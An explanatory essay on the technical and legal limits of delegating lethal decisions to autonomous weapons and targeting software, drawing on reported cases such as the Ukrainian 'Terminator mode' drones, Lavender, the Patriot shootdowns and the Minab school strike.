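# Technical and Legal Limits on Delegating Consequential Decisions to Autonomous Systems

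## What does it mean to delegate a consequential decision to a machine?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, runs without needing a person at each step. Some drive cars, some pay invoices or score applications for benefits, and some are weapons. People hesitate to delegate a decision to such a system when a mistake could kill, injure or ruin somebody, and most of their reasons concern either what the machine can do or what the law allows. These technical and legal reasons are easy to confuse. For example, a lawyer may raise the technical objection that a weapon misses its target, while an engineer may raise the legal objection that nobody would be held responsible when it does.

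In the middle of 2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, Ukrainian forces reportedly launched ten small drones in "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched the area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. Nobody could have approved the strikes, because the drones had no operator connection and sent back no video. Ukrainian forces later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who spoke to New Scientist, and it spread in June 2026 through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The story therefore rests on one drone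 developer's word, and even the result is an inference, but it clearly illustrates the kind of delegation people argue about.

### Deciding and acting

To delegate is to give a system the power to decide or do something that a person would otherwise decide or do. A decision is the choice to do something to a particular person or object, or to whatever fits a description. An action, such as firing, braking, paying or sending, carries out that choice.

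People can delegate a decision without delegating the action that carries it out, or the action without the decision. A pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it has delegated the steering but kept the decision. An office where software refuses a claim for benefits and a clerk posts the letter has delegated the decision but kept the action. Near Chasiv Yar, the drones selected which men and which truck to strike, as well as flying there and striking them. But somebody had chosen the place and the hour, knowing that, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "Everything it sees will be killed", and so had already made a decision about whatever the drones might find there.

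The difference between steering to a target and choosing it also affects how to interpret evidence. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the wreck held an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded the drone had guided itself. A missing antenna is decent evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but much weaker evidence that the drone chose its target, because a person could have loaded coordinates or a picture before launch.

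### The person's place in the loop

Soldiers and engineers describe human involvement in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, chooses and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision. The ten drones operated with humans out of the loop in the strictest sense, because once the link was cut, no one could call them back.

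Much of the debate borrows its vocabulary from the US military. The Department of Defense's directive governing autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change looks cosmetic.

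Because the directive's definition uses the word "can", a drone that a pilot normally flies counts as autonomous if it also has a mode in which it selects and attacks targets on its own. A semi-autonomous weapon is one whose makers intend it to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive defines such groups quite narrowly. An operator who picks a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific group, but one who sends a weapon to hit any tank of a certain model has named only a class and left the selection to the weapon.

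The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous with in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous with on the loop, and fully autonomous with out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, instead uses "semi-autonomous" as another name for on the loop. The Congressional Research Service's usage is safer to adopt because it fits the Pentagon's own glossary.

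A sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area shows why people keep disagreeing about whether a human is on the loop, since the commander who turned it on can also turn it off. *Warfare* classes the gun as out of the loop, together with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, on the ground that a person watching such a system cannot keep pace with it. The Pentagon's glossary more exactly defines a supervised system as one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so an off switch that a person can reach only after that damage would not qualify.

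The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon does after activation, not on whether it uses artificial intelligence, and the UN talks on these weapons use a similar description. A gun wired to a motion sensor can meet the definition without any AI, while a drone that uses AI to navigate and spot vehicles does not meet it if a person chooses every target. The Turkish broadcaster A News said in a November 2026 explainer that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI and that many military drones are not autonomous. AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, and the directive adds separate requirements for weapons that contain it. The directive also excludes mines by name, although a mine too explodes without anyone's approval.

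US policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, although officials and commentators often say it does (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Defense Department's directive on these weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service interprets it, a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding how, when, where and why to deploy the weapon, which may then operate alone. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

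### Three duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It already applies to autonomous weapons, regardless of the outcome of talks on new rules for them. Most legal arguments about these weapons concern the same three duties.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, meaning fighters and objects that serve a military purpose. Civilians may not be attacked except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker must tell a pickup truck with a machine gun mounted on the back, which is a lawful target, from the same model of truck with a family in it, which is not.

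Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. An attacker must not proceed if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to weigh them case by case, using what is known before the attack. Almost anyone would consider it excessive to destroy a full apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof, but people would disagree if the basement held an army's headquarters.

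Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is what it seems, choosing the weapon and time of attack carefully, and calling off an attack when the facts change. If buses cross a bridge at noon, and a strike at night would destroy it just as surely, the commander should wait for night.

The ten drones would attack everything they saw, so they could not themselves distinguish between targets. Any lawful use of them would therefore depend on the people who launched them knowing that only enemy soldiers were in the area and that nobody else would enter before the drones had finished. With the link cut, those people could not have called the attack off if they turned out to be wrong.

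### Kinds of obstacle

A technical limit is a limit on what a system can do, or on what anyone can show about what it does. The obvious kind is error, such as when a system misidentifies a tractor as a tank. The Pentagon's list of causes of failure includes bad code, but also jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

A separate problem is that users may not know how often a system errs, even if it errs very rarely. Homeland Security News Wire describes a bad case of this in weapons that keep learning after deployment. Testers can measure how a fixed system performs in known scenarios and find its weak points. But if the system updates itself on battlefield data, the test results may no longer apply, and an enemy can use camouflage or electronic warfare to corrupt what it learns.

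The simplest legal limit on delegation is a ban. Ukraine reportedly bans the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, though Tom's Hardware adds that government decision-makers were in talks with defence companies about relaxing the ban. Neither that article nor the one in Small Wars Journal specifies whether the ban is a statute or a military rule. The law can also permit delegation but set a standard that the system fails to meet. For example, a weapon might fail because it could not tell the two pickup trucks apart.

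The remaining legal limit is that courts may be unable to hold anyone liable after a machine causes harm. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*), which a machine lacks. *Warfare* treats the person who switched the machine on as a better candidate for guilt, but concedes that this may seem unfair when the machine did something unpredictable. The lack of liability does not stop anyone from using the weapon, and if anything it reduces the user's legal risk. It counts as a limit because critics argue that the weapon's use should be forbidden when nobody can be punished for the harm.

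Policy is another kind of limit, which an organisation sets for itself and can remove. Under the US directive, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need, and Congress has not written the directive's requirements into statute.

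Some Pentagon policy is even less binding. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

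Ethical objections can apply even when law and policy both permit an act. One academic who heard about the ten drones called the attack a theft of human dignity. That objection is to machines doing the killing, so it would apply even if every victim had been a lawful target.

### Would the obstacle remain if the machine made no mistakes?

A thought experiment about a machine that makes no mistakes helps separate the obstacles to delegation. A mistake here means force against people or things that the users did not mean to hit or could not lawfully hit, which is close to what the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement". The US directive aims only to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and its drafters added that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

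In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, allowed that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he held that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service. This objection would not apply to a flawless model, provided people knew it was flawless. If a machine never erred but nobody had found a way to test it, a careful commander would have no better grounds for trusting it than today's systems. The question that separates technical objections from other kinds is therefore whether they would still apply to a machine that makes no mistakes and whose users have good evidence of that. Without the second condition, lack of proof would remain an obstacle and would look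 like more than a technical problem.

By contrast, Ukraine's reported ban on AI in the final stage would still apply to a drone that worked perfectly. If the government imposed the ban because it feared errors, it might then repeal it. But an obstacle can remain after the reason for it has gone, so both are worth examining.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

When a delegated action does harm, people ask who is responsible, and they may mean any of four things.

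- Moral responsibility is a matter of whether a person deserves blame, and philosophers speak of a responsibility gap where nobody fairly does.
- Criminal guilt is what a court finds when a person has committed an offence, usually with a guilty mind, and it exposes that person to punishment.
- Civil liability is a duty to compensate the victim, which a company can owe as well as a person, in some cases without being at fault.
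- State responsibility is a country's duty under international law to answer for breaches by its armed forces and other organs, and to make reparation.

Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as those who might answer for an autonomous attack. Which of them should answer may depend on what "answer for" means. If the strike in Zaporizhzhia was unlawful, Russia could owe reparation for the three deaths even if no one ever finds out which soldier launched the drone.

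## If a person sets the terms and a machine acts later, who made the decision?

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has argued that the commander decides and the weapon only carries out the decision. Its working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) uses as examples the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which homes on radar, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell. People program each one to sense a category of target, and it then steers itself to what it finds. The United States accepts that such a weapon may "select" its target, but keeps the word in quotation marks and denies that this is "a delegation of decision-making from humans to machines". It argues that soldiers fire the weapon to achieve a particular effect, and that the sensors and programming help them do so.

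The legal half of the argument is that the law of war gives duties to people, not weapons. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) states that the law requires only that people be able to use a weapon in a way that respects distinction, not that the weapon itself determine whether its target is military. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which the United States quoted in a 2024 submission to the UN, holds that "[t]he law of war does not require weapons to make legal determinations", even if a weapon makes factual ones, "such as whether to fire". Calling that a factual question is odd. Whether one radio signal matches another is a matter of fact, but whether to fire is a matter of fact only if somebody has already decided that a match is reason enough, and the American position is that somebody has made that decision.

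The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, starts from what the weapon's user knows. AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability* quotes the ICRC's definition, in which an autonomous weapon "self-initiates a strike" in response to its sensors and "on the basis of a generalized target profile". Because the profile describes only a kind of target, the person who activates the weapon does not know which particular target it will strike, or exactly when or where.

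The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) describes three ways to use autonomy. In one, the weapon engages "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" when they activated it. The 2024 submission calls autonomous weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons" because people can rely on them to select and engage targets. But American officials do not accept that a commander must know of a particular target to have decided on it. Whether they are right depends on how much the commander settled by describing the target.

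### How a target profile works

Consider a munition that hunts for the radar vehicles of an air defence battery.

1. Long before the mission, analysts record the signals that enemy radars give off and store them in a library of signatures. They look for signals that, in the words of the 2018 paper, are "generally not found naturally or among civilian objects".
2. Before launch, planners choose which signatures the munition may attack, and they set a search area and a time limit.
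3. In flight, the munition's antenna picks up a signal, and its software compares the signal with the chosen signatures.
4. Signals fade, overlap and bounce off buildings, so a match is rarely exact. The software gives each comparison a score, and engineers have fixed in advance how high a score counts as a match. A lower bar finds more radars and also produces more false matches.
5. When a score clears the bar, the munition steers to the source of the signal and explodes.

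Before launch, people decide to strike anything that fits a certain description. The munition then classifies a particular vehicle on a particular road as fitting it. No person made that finding, although the United States is right that the munition has no free choice in the matter.

A profile can include only what a sensor can measure, but the law often depends on other facts. A house becomes a lawful target when soldiers fire from it and may stop being one when they leave, yet it looks the same from the air throughout. A soldier trying to surrender wears the same uniform as one who is not. The ICRC (2026) has asked states to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" and to prohibit those that target people directly. Objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars, are military because of what they are rather than how they are being used at the time. A sensor-based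 profile comes closest to matching the legal category for these objects.

### Weapons that armies already use

The United States relies heavily on precedent. In its 2024 submission, it says that ships have carried the Phalanx gun and the Aegis air defence system "for decades without controversy". A Phalanx gun tracks missiles and shells as they approach the ship and fires without waiting for a gunner. The officer who switches it on does not know which missile will come, or whether any will. But very little that flies at a warship in that way is civilian, so the officer knows a good deal about whatever the gun will hit. However, the 2018 paper itself mentions that Patriot, a land-based air defence system, has shot down friendly aircraft, and suggests that such failures are often due to operator error.

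Mines are an older but weaker precedent. The 2019 paper describes a commander who expects enemy tanks to come through a mountain pass and lays anti-tank mines there. Using the mines can be lawful even though the commander has no particular tank in mind. But at an online session of the UN talks in May 2025, American delegates wanted to leave simple contact mines out of the discussion (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). They said that close-in guns and loitering munitions can generally identify a target, whereas a contact mine explodes when something touches it, and that mines already have their own rules. Mines show that a person may lawfully set a weapon without knowing what will trigger it, but they are poor evidence that this needs no special rules, since states wrote special rules for mines.

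How people use a radar-homing weapon determines whether they delegate the choice of target to it. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, an operator fires at an enemy missile battery, and the missile uses its library of signatures to find it. Like the pilot with the homing missile, this operator has delegated only the steering. A loitering munition, which is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack, might carry the same library. If its operator sends it to wait for any radar that switches on, the operator has not chosen a particular radar. The software could be identical in both cases, but only the first operator knew at launch what the weapon was meant to hit.

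### Type, area, duration and number

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes three kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment where it is used, and through interaction with the weapon during use. People can exercise the first two before launch. At the May 2025 session, French delegates spoke of limiting a mission in time and space and to specific objectives, and Russian delegates listed the type of target, duration, geographical scope and scale of use. States are also negotiating a text that would limit area and duration. These settings determine how much a person has decided in advance.

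How much a commander can infer from a match depends on the type of target. A civilian object is unlikely to fit the description "radar of this model" but could easily fit "vehicle."

The area in which a weapon may operate determines which objects it might find that match its target description. The 2018 paper gives the extreme case of a weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a lawful target, so sending the weapon there is much like shelling it with artillery. A commander who sends the weapon along a public road cannot be similarly sure that whatever it strikes will be a lawful target.

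The longer a weapon stays active, the older the commander's information may be when it strikes. An anti-tank mine is very limited in area and number, since it occupies a single spot and explodes once. But if nobody clears it and it cannot deactivate itself, it can outlast the war, and a bus driving through the pass may set it off.

The more engagements a weapon carries out, the more often it relies on the same judgement before anybody checks it. If a single munition hits the wrong vehicle, its user may learn of the mistake before launching another, but a weapon that can strike twenty times may repeat the mistake with each strike.

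A strict limit on one setting can make up for a loose limit on another. For example, a Phalanx gun may stay on for days and fire many times because its targets are so distinctive and it defends only the air close to the ship.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how strongly area and duration affect the risk. Suppose one munition is looking for radar vehicles. In each square kilometre, 0.5 civilian vehicles that resemble them come into its view every hour, and it misidentifies 1% of these as targets. Then:

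expected wrongful engagements = lookalikes per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × share misidentified

If the munition searches 20 square kilometres for half an hour, it meets 0.5 × 20 × 0.5 = 5 lookalikes. One per cent of 5 is 0.05 expected wrongful engagements, and the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If it searches 200 square kilometres for five hours, it meets 500 lookalikes. The expected number rises to 5, and the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is over 99%. (A single munition explodes only once, so the 5 counts how often it would take a civilian vehicle for a target if it could carry on searching.)

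The munition is the same in both searches and is 99% accurate on lookalikes. The commander made an unlikely accident nearly certain by multiplying both the search area and the search time by ten.

The calculation assumes that the munition finds no true target first. It might destroy a real radar vehicle in the first ten minutes, which would end the danger its search poses to civilians. If it found and recognised real targets four times as often as it misidentified civilian vehicles, the chance of a wrongful strike could never exceed one in five, however long it searched. The calculation also treats each misidentification as independent. If the software misidentified one local model of delivery van every time, the danger would depend on where those vans drive.

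Under the American reading of the law, a commander also needs roughly these estimates. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says that estimates of expected harm to civilians should consider, among other things, the civilians present in the area during the operation, the performance of the weapon's autonomous functions, and the number of military targets there. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, argues that distinction limits when and where people may use such weapons but supports no blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. That seems right for the two searches, because a lawyer who objected to the munition itself would miss the difference between the searches.

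### The time between authorisation and attack

A commander judges the facts when authorising an attack, but those facts may change before the weapon strikes. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, call this gap between authorisation and strike "temporal displacement" and warn that it lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system later did. They write about cyber weapons, which can spread far after they are authorised. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread by itself well beyond Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. US prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over it, but no public record shows who authorised it to spread that far.

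The US government acknowledges the problem in its 2018 paper. If negotiators agree a ceasefire after a commander authorises an attack but before the weapon strikes, the government says the attack could count as "unintended", even if the weapon hits exactly the target the commander authorised. Better recognition would not prevent this, because a ceasefire does not change the signal a radar gives off. A weapon that never confused one object with another could still make this kind of mistake unless somebody got news of the ceasefire to it.

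The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses design requirements to limit the problem. In the 2012 version, a weapon had to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions. If it could not, it had to stop or ask an operator. The 2023 text, reprinted in Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A time limit keeps the commander's information from getting too old, but the information can still become false before the time runs out. Asking an operator would help more, but it requires a working communications link. The drones near Chasiv Yar had none, and armies want these weapons partly for places where the enemy jams the link.

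Delegates at the May 2025 session disagreed about how much human control can come before the attack. The German delegates said people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages targets, and the Australian delegates said the law does not necessarily require control at the moment of engagement. Human Rights Watch answered that control "should be exercised at the time of attack, not long before", because somebody has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for that specific attack. This requirement seems too strict for a Phalanx gun, since nobody could make that judgment for each incoming missile in the seconds available. It is much more persuasive for a munition that spends five hours over a road. The ICRC's delegates asked for control over the weapon's effects, without requiring direct physical control at all times. A decision made early could meet that standard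 if the facts are unlikely to change, as on an empty stretch of sea.

The 2019 American paper notes that activating a weapon might not in itself be an "attack" in the legal sense. If the attack begins only when the weapon fires, there may be nobody making a decision at that moment. Under the American approach, people can take precautions earlier, such as warning civilians, choosing a time when few are nearby, or using self-destructing munitions. They can also monitor the weapon where feasible. All of these reduce the risk, but only monitoring gives anyone a chance to notice that the facts have changed.

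### Deciding on a target and accepting a risk

American officials also stress that the people who use a weapon remain responsible for it. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a position on which the commander or operator stays accountable for the outcome. Even if the law always worked that way, it would not show who made the decision. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without having chosen whom the dog would bite. (Who would have to answer for the radar munition's error is a question of liability.)

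A better test is to compare what was struck with what the person decided beforehand. Someone who orders the destruction of every radar vehicle in a valley before noon has decided on each of them, including the ones nobody has seen yet. This is true only if the object fits the description and the facts that made it a target at launch still hold when the weapon strikes. If both conditions are met, the American account is correct that the weapon carried out a decision a person had made about that vehicle, even though the person could not have pointed to it.

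The first condition fails if the munition destroys a baker's van instead, and the second fails if it strikes after a ceasefire, even if it hits a real radar. Nobody decided to strike the van, but the commander accepted some chance of mistakenly destroying a civilian vehicle, and the system determined which one. Commanders also accept risks to civilians when they use ordinary artillery, and the law does not forbid every such risk. But accepting a risk is a different decision from choosing a target, and it needs a different justification, namely an estimate of how large the risk is.

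Nobody knows at launch whether the conditions will hold. Tight limits on type, area, duration and number can make it nearly certain that they will, and then the launch is in practice a decision about whatever the weapon strikes. In the illustration, the search is wide, so the commander is mostly accepting a risk. The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A commander who relies on a profile has to overcome that presumption in advance, for objects nobody has looked at. This may well be possible on the open sea, with a distinctive signature and a short time limit.

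A very broad target description can include civilians even when the machine makes no recognition error. If the account of the drones near Chasiv Yar is right, a civilian who walked into the area would have fully matched the drones' target description. The people who launched the drones would have decided on that civilian's death along with the soldiers', without knowing a civilian was there.

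## If a machine recommends and a person approves, who made the decision?

A decision-support system proposes a target, and a person approves or rejects it before anyone fires. This reverses the order in the radar munition's search, where the person acts first and the software chooses afterwards. Formally, the approver makes the decision, because no strike happens without them. The Pentagon takes this view of its own tools. An official told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV republished, that the tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

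The software also falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon because a person has to approve its recommendations. But Marta Bo, who writes on the law of war crimes, notes that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons work alike until the moment of attack, because both match data against a profile of what counts as a target. An army could turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon by removing the approval step. The effect of removing it would depend on how approvers use their chance to refuse.

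### From data to approval

A system that recommends people as targets starts with data an army has collected about a population, such as phone records, drone footage and informants' reports. Developers typically give the software examples of known fighters, and it learns which patterns in the data tend to go with them. Regularly changing one's phone number can be one such pattern, according to Bo. The software then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the examples.

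As with the radar munition, someone has to set the cut-off score for a match, and a lower cut-off produces more mistaken matches. An officer receives the names above the cut-off as nominations, perhaps with a location, and that officer or a superior approves the strike.

A nomination ("this man is a fighter") is an estimate, though it may look like a finding of fact. It depends on whom the developers used as examples and on where someone set the cut-off. An approver who sees only the name cannot tell a strong case from one that barely passed the cut-off.

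Armies may also divide one decision among several programs. The Conversation describes three that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Habsora identifies buildings to bomb, Lavender identifies people, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list comes home, often to his family. As described, none of these outputs determines whether the harm to the family would be excessive, so an officer who treats the alert as an instruction to strike has skipped that question.

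### Twenty seconds per target

In *Lavender*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army had used software of that name to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for bombing. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. They said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without requiring them to check why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source, who described the human role as a "rubber stamp", reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target to make sure it was a man.

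The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of a sample. Bo warns that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances, and circumstances change quickly in a war as people move and swap phones.

The army rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other on whether analysts did examine each target, which matters more than whether Lavender is called a database. Outsiders cannot check either account because the sources are anonymous and the army's records are closed.

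If the sources are right, the short reviews saved the army a lot of time. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At one hour each, a team of twenty working eight-hour days would need about 231 days. An army that wanted thousands of targets within weeks could not have given each name an hour without far more staff.

The check that officers reportedly made could catch very few errors. It would reveal a mistake if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who had borrowed a militant's phone. On this account, the officers decided only whether the target was male. Whoever authorised wholesale use of the lists had decided to attack anyone the software marked, much as a commander who launches a munition with a broad target profile decides to attack whatever fits it. That was still a human decision, but someone other than the officers made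 it, before any of the names came up.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning of it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually right. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and some followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it. The experiment shows that a person with a good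 machine can do worse than a person alone, but it is weak evidence of how often a trained officer would make the same mistakes, because students at a simulator have little at stake.

People do not always defer, however. Bo cites medical studies in which people tolerated AI errors less than human errors. An approver who has seen the software fail badly may start rejecting sound recommendations.

The best-known military errors of commission are the Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both of its crew. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

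The British Ministry of Defence published its summary of the Tornado accident in 2004. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the crew, believing it was coming for them, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the jet's identification equipment was probably not working. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The battery was also operating alone, without communications that might have given it a wider picture of the sky. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

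A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the Patriot in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software. It wanted the operators to have more control.

The Tornado's crew died because a machine misidentified a radar track and people believed it. Automation bias alone doesn't adequately explain the operators' decision, because they had a minute to act, no second source of information and training that favoured firing. An unbiased person in the same position, who thought a missile was coming, might well have fired too.

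### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

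The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

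Before the attack, staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven is software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan strikes. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past wars, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

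These facts leave AI's role less clear than many headlines suggest. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* acknowledges that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It also cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and ranked targets in the campaign, but this does not show what the software did with the school site. No one has published what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen, or how long they looked. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

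The officials say that some personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why staff expected this. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

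UN investigators reported in September 2026 that they had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They found that the school building was "the intended point of impact" (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026), which rules out a stray missile. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, adds that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. The officials cited by Bloomberg stress the outdated database entry. Both explanations could be true, but they place the error at different points, and Maven matters more to the one about the database.

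The Pentagon has not publicly settled the question. Officials told Bloomberg that its inquiry had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended in mid-October to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, but the department maintained that the investigation was still going on. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that nobody had yet given the causes of the strike. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relayed Iran's Press TV.

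Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help assess a target, so Minab also raises doubts about how much safety extra approvals add. Suppose ten reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a site has changed. If each looks at separate evidence, all ten will miss the change only about once in a thousand cases, but if they all read the same wrong database entry and nothing else, they will miss it every time.

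### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had very little control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

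Bo describes the same pattern in studies of aviation accidents. As automated systems took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed with the pilot. A commentary in The Jerusalem Post raises the same concern about soldiers. It argues that people will always look for someone to hold responsible and may wrongly choose the fighter in the field, the last person in the chain.

In its 2018 paper to the UN, the United States attributed failures like the Patriot shootdowns largely to operator error. But an operator can make the final error without being its main cause. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence, and it traced the accident partly to the system's criteria and the crew's training.

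Minab, so far, looks like the opposite problem, because nobody has publicly taken the blame. Palantir can point to the government's data, and the staff who used Maven can point to the lack of a warning. Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how blame shifted in the same way in earlier strikes that didn't involve AI. The person who estimates casualties can feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure, while the commander can believe that the information was good. Adding software gives everyone involved one more thing to blame. Which pattern appears probably depends on how many people handled the target. A Patriot crew is small and easy to identify, whereas a target list passes through many offices.

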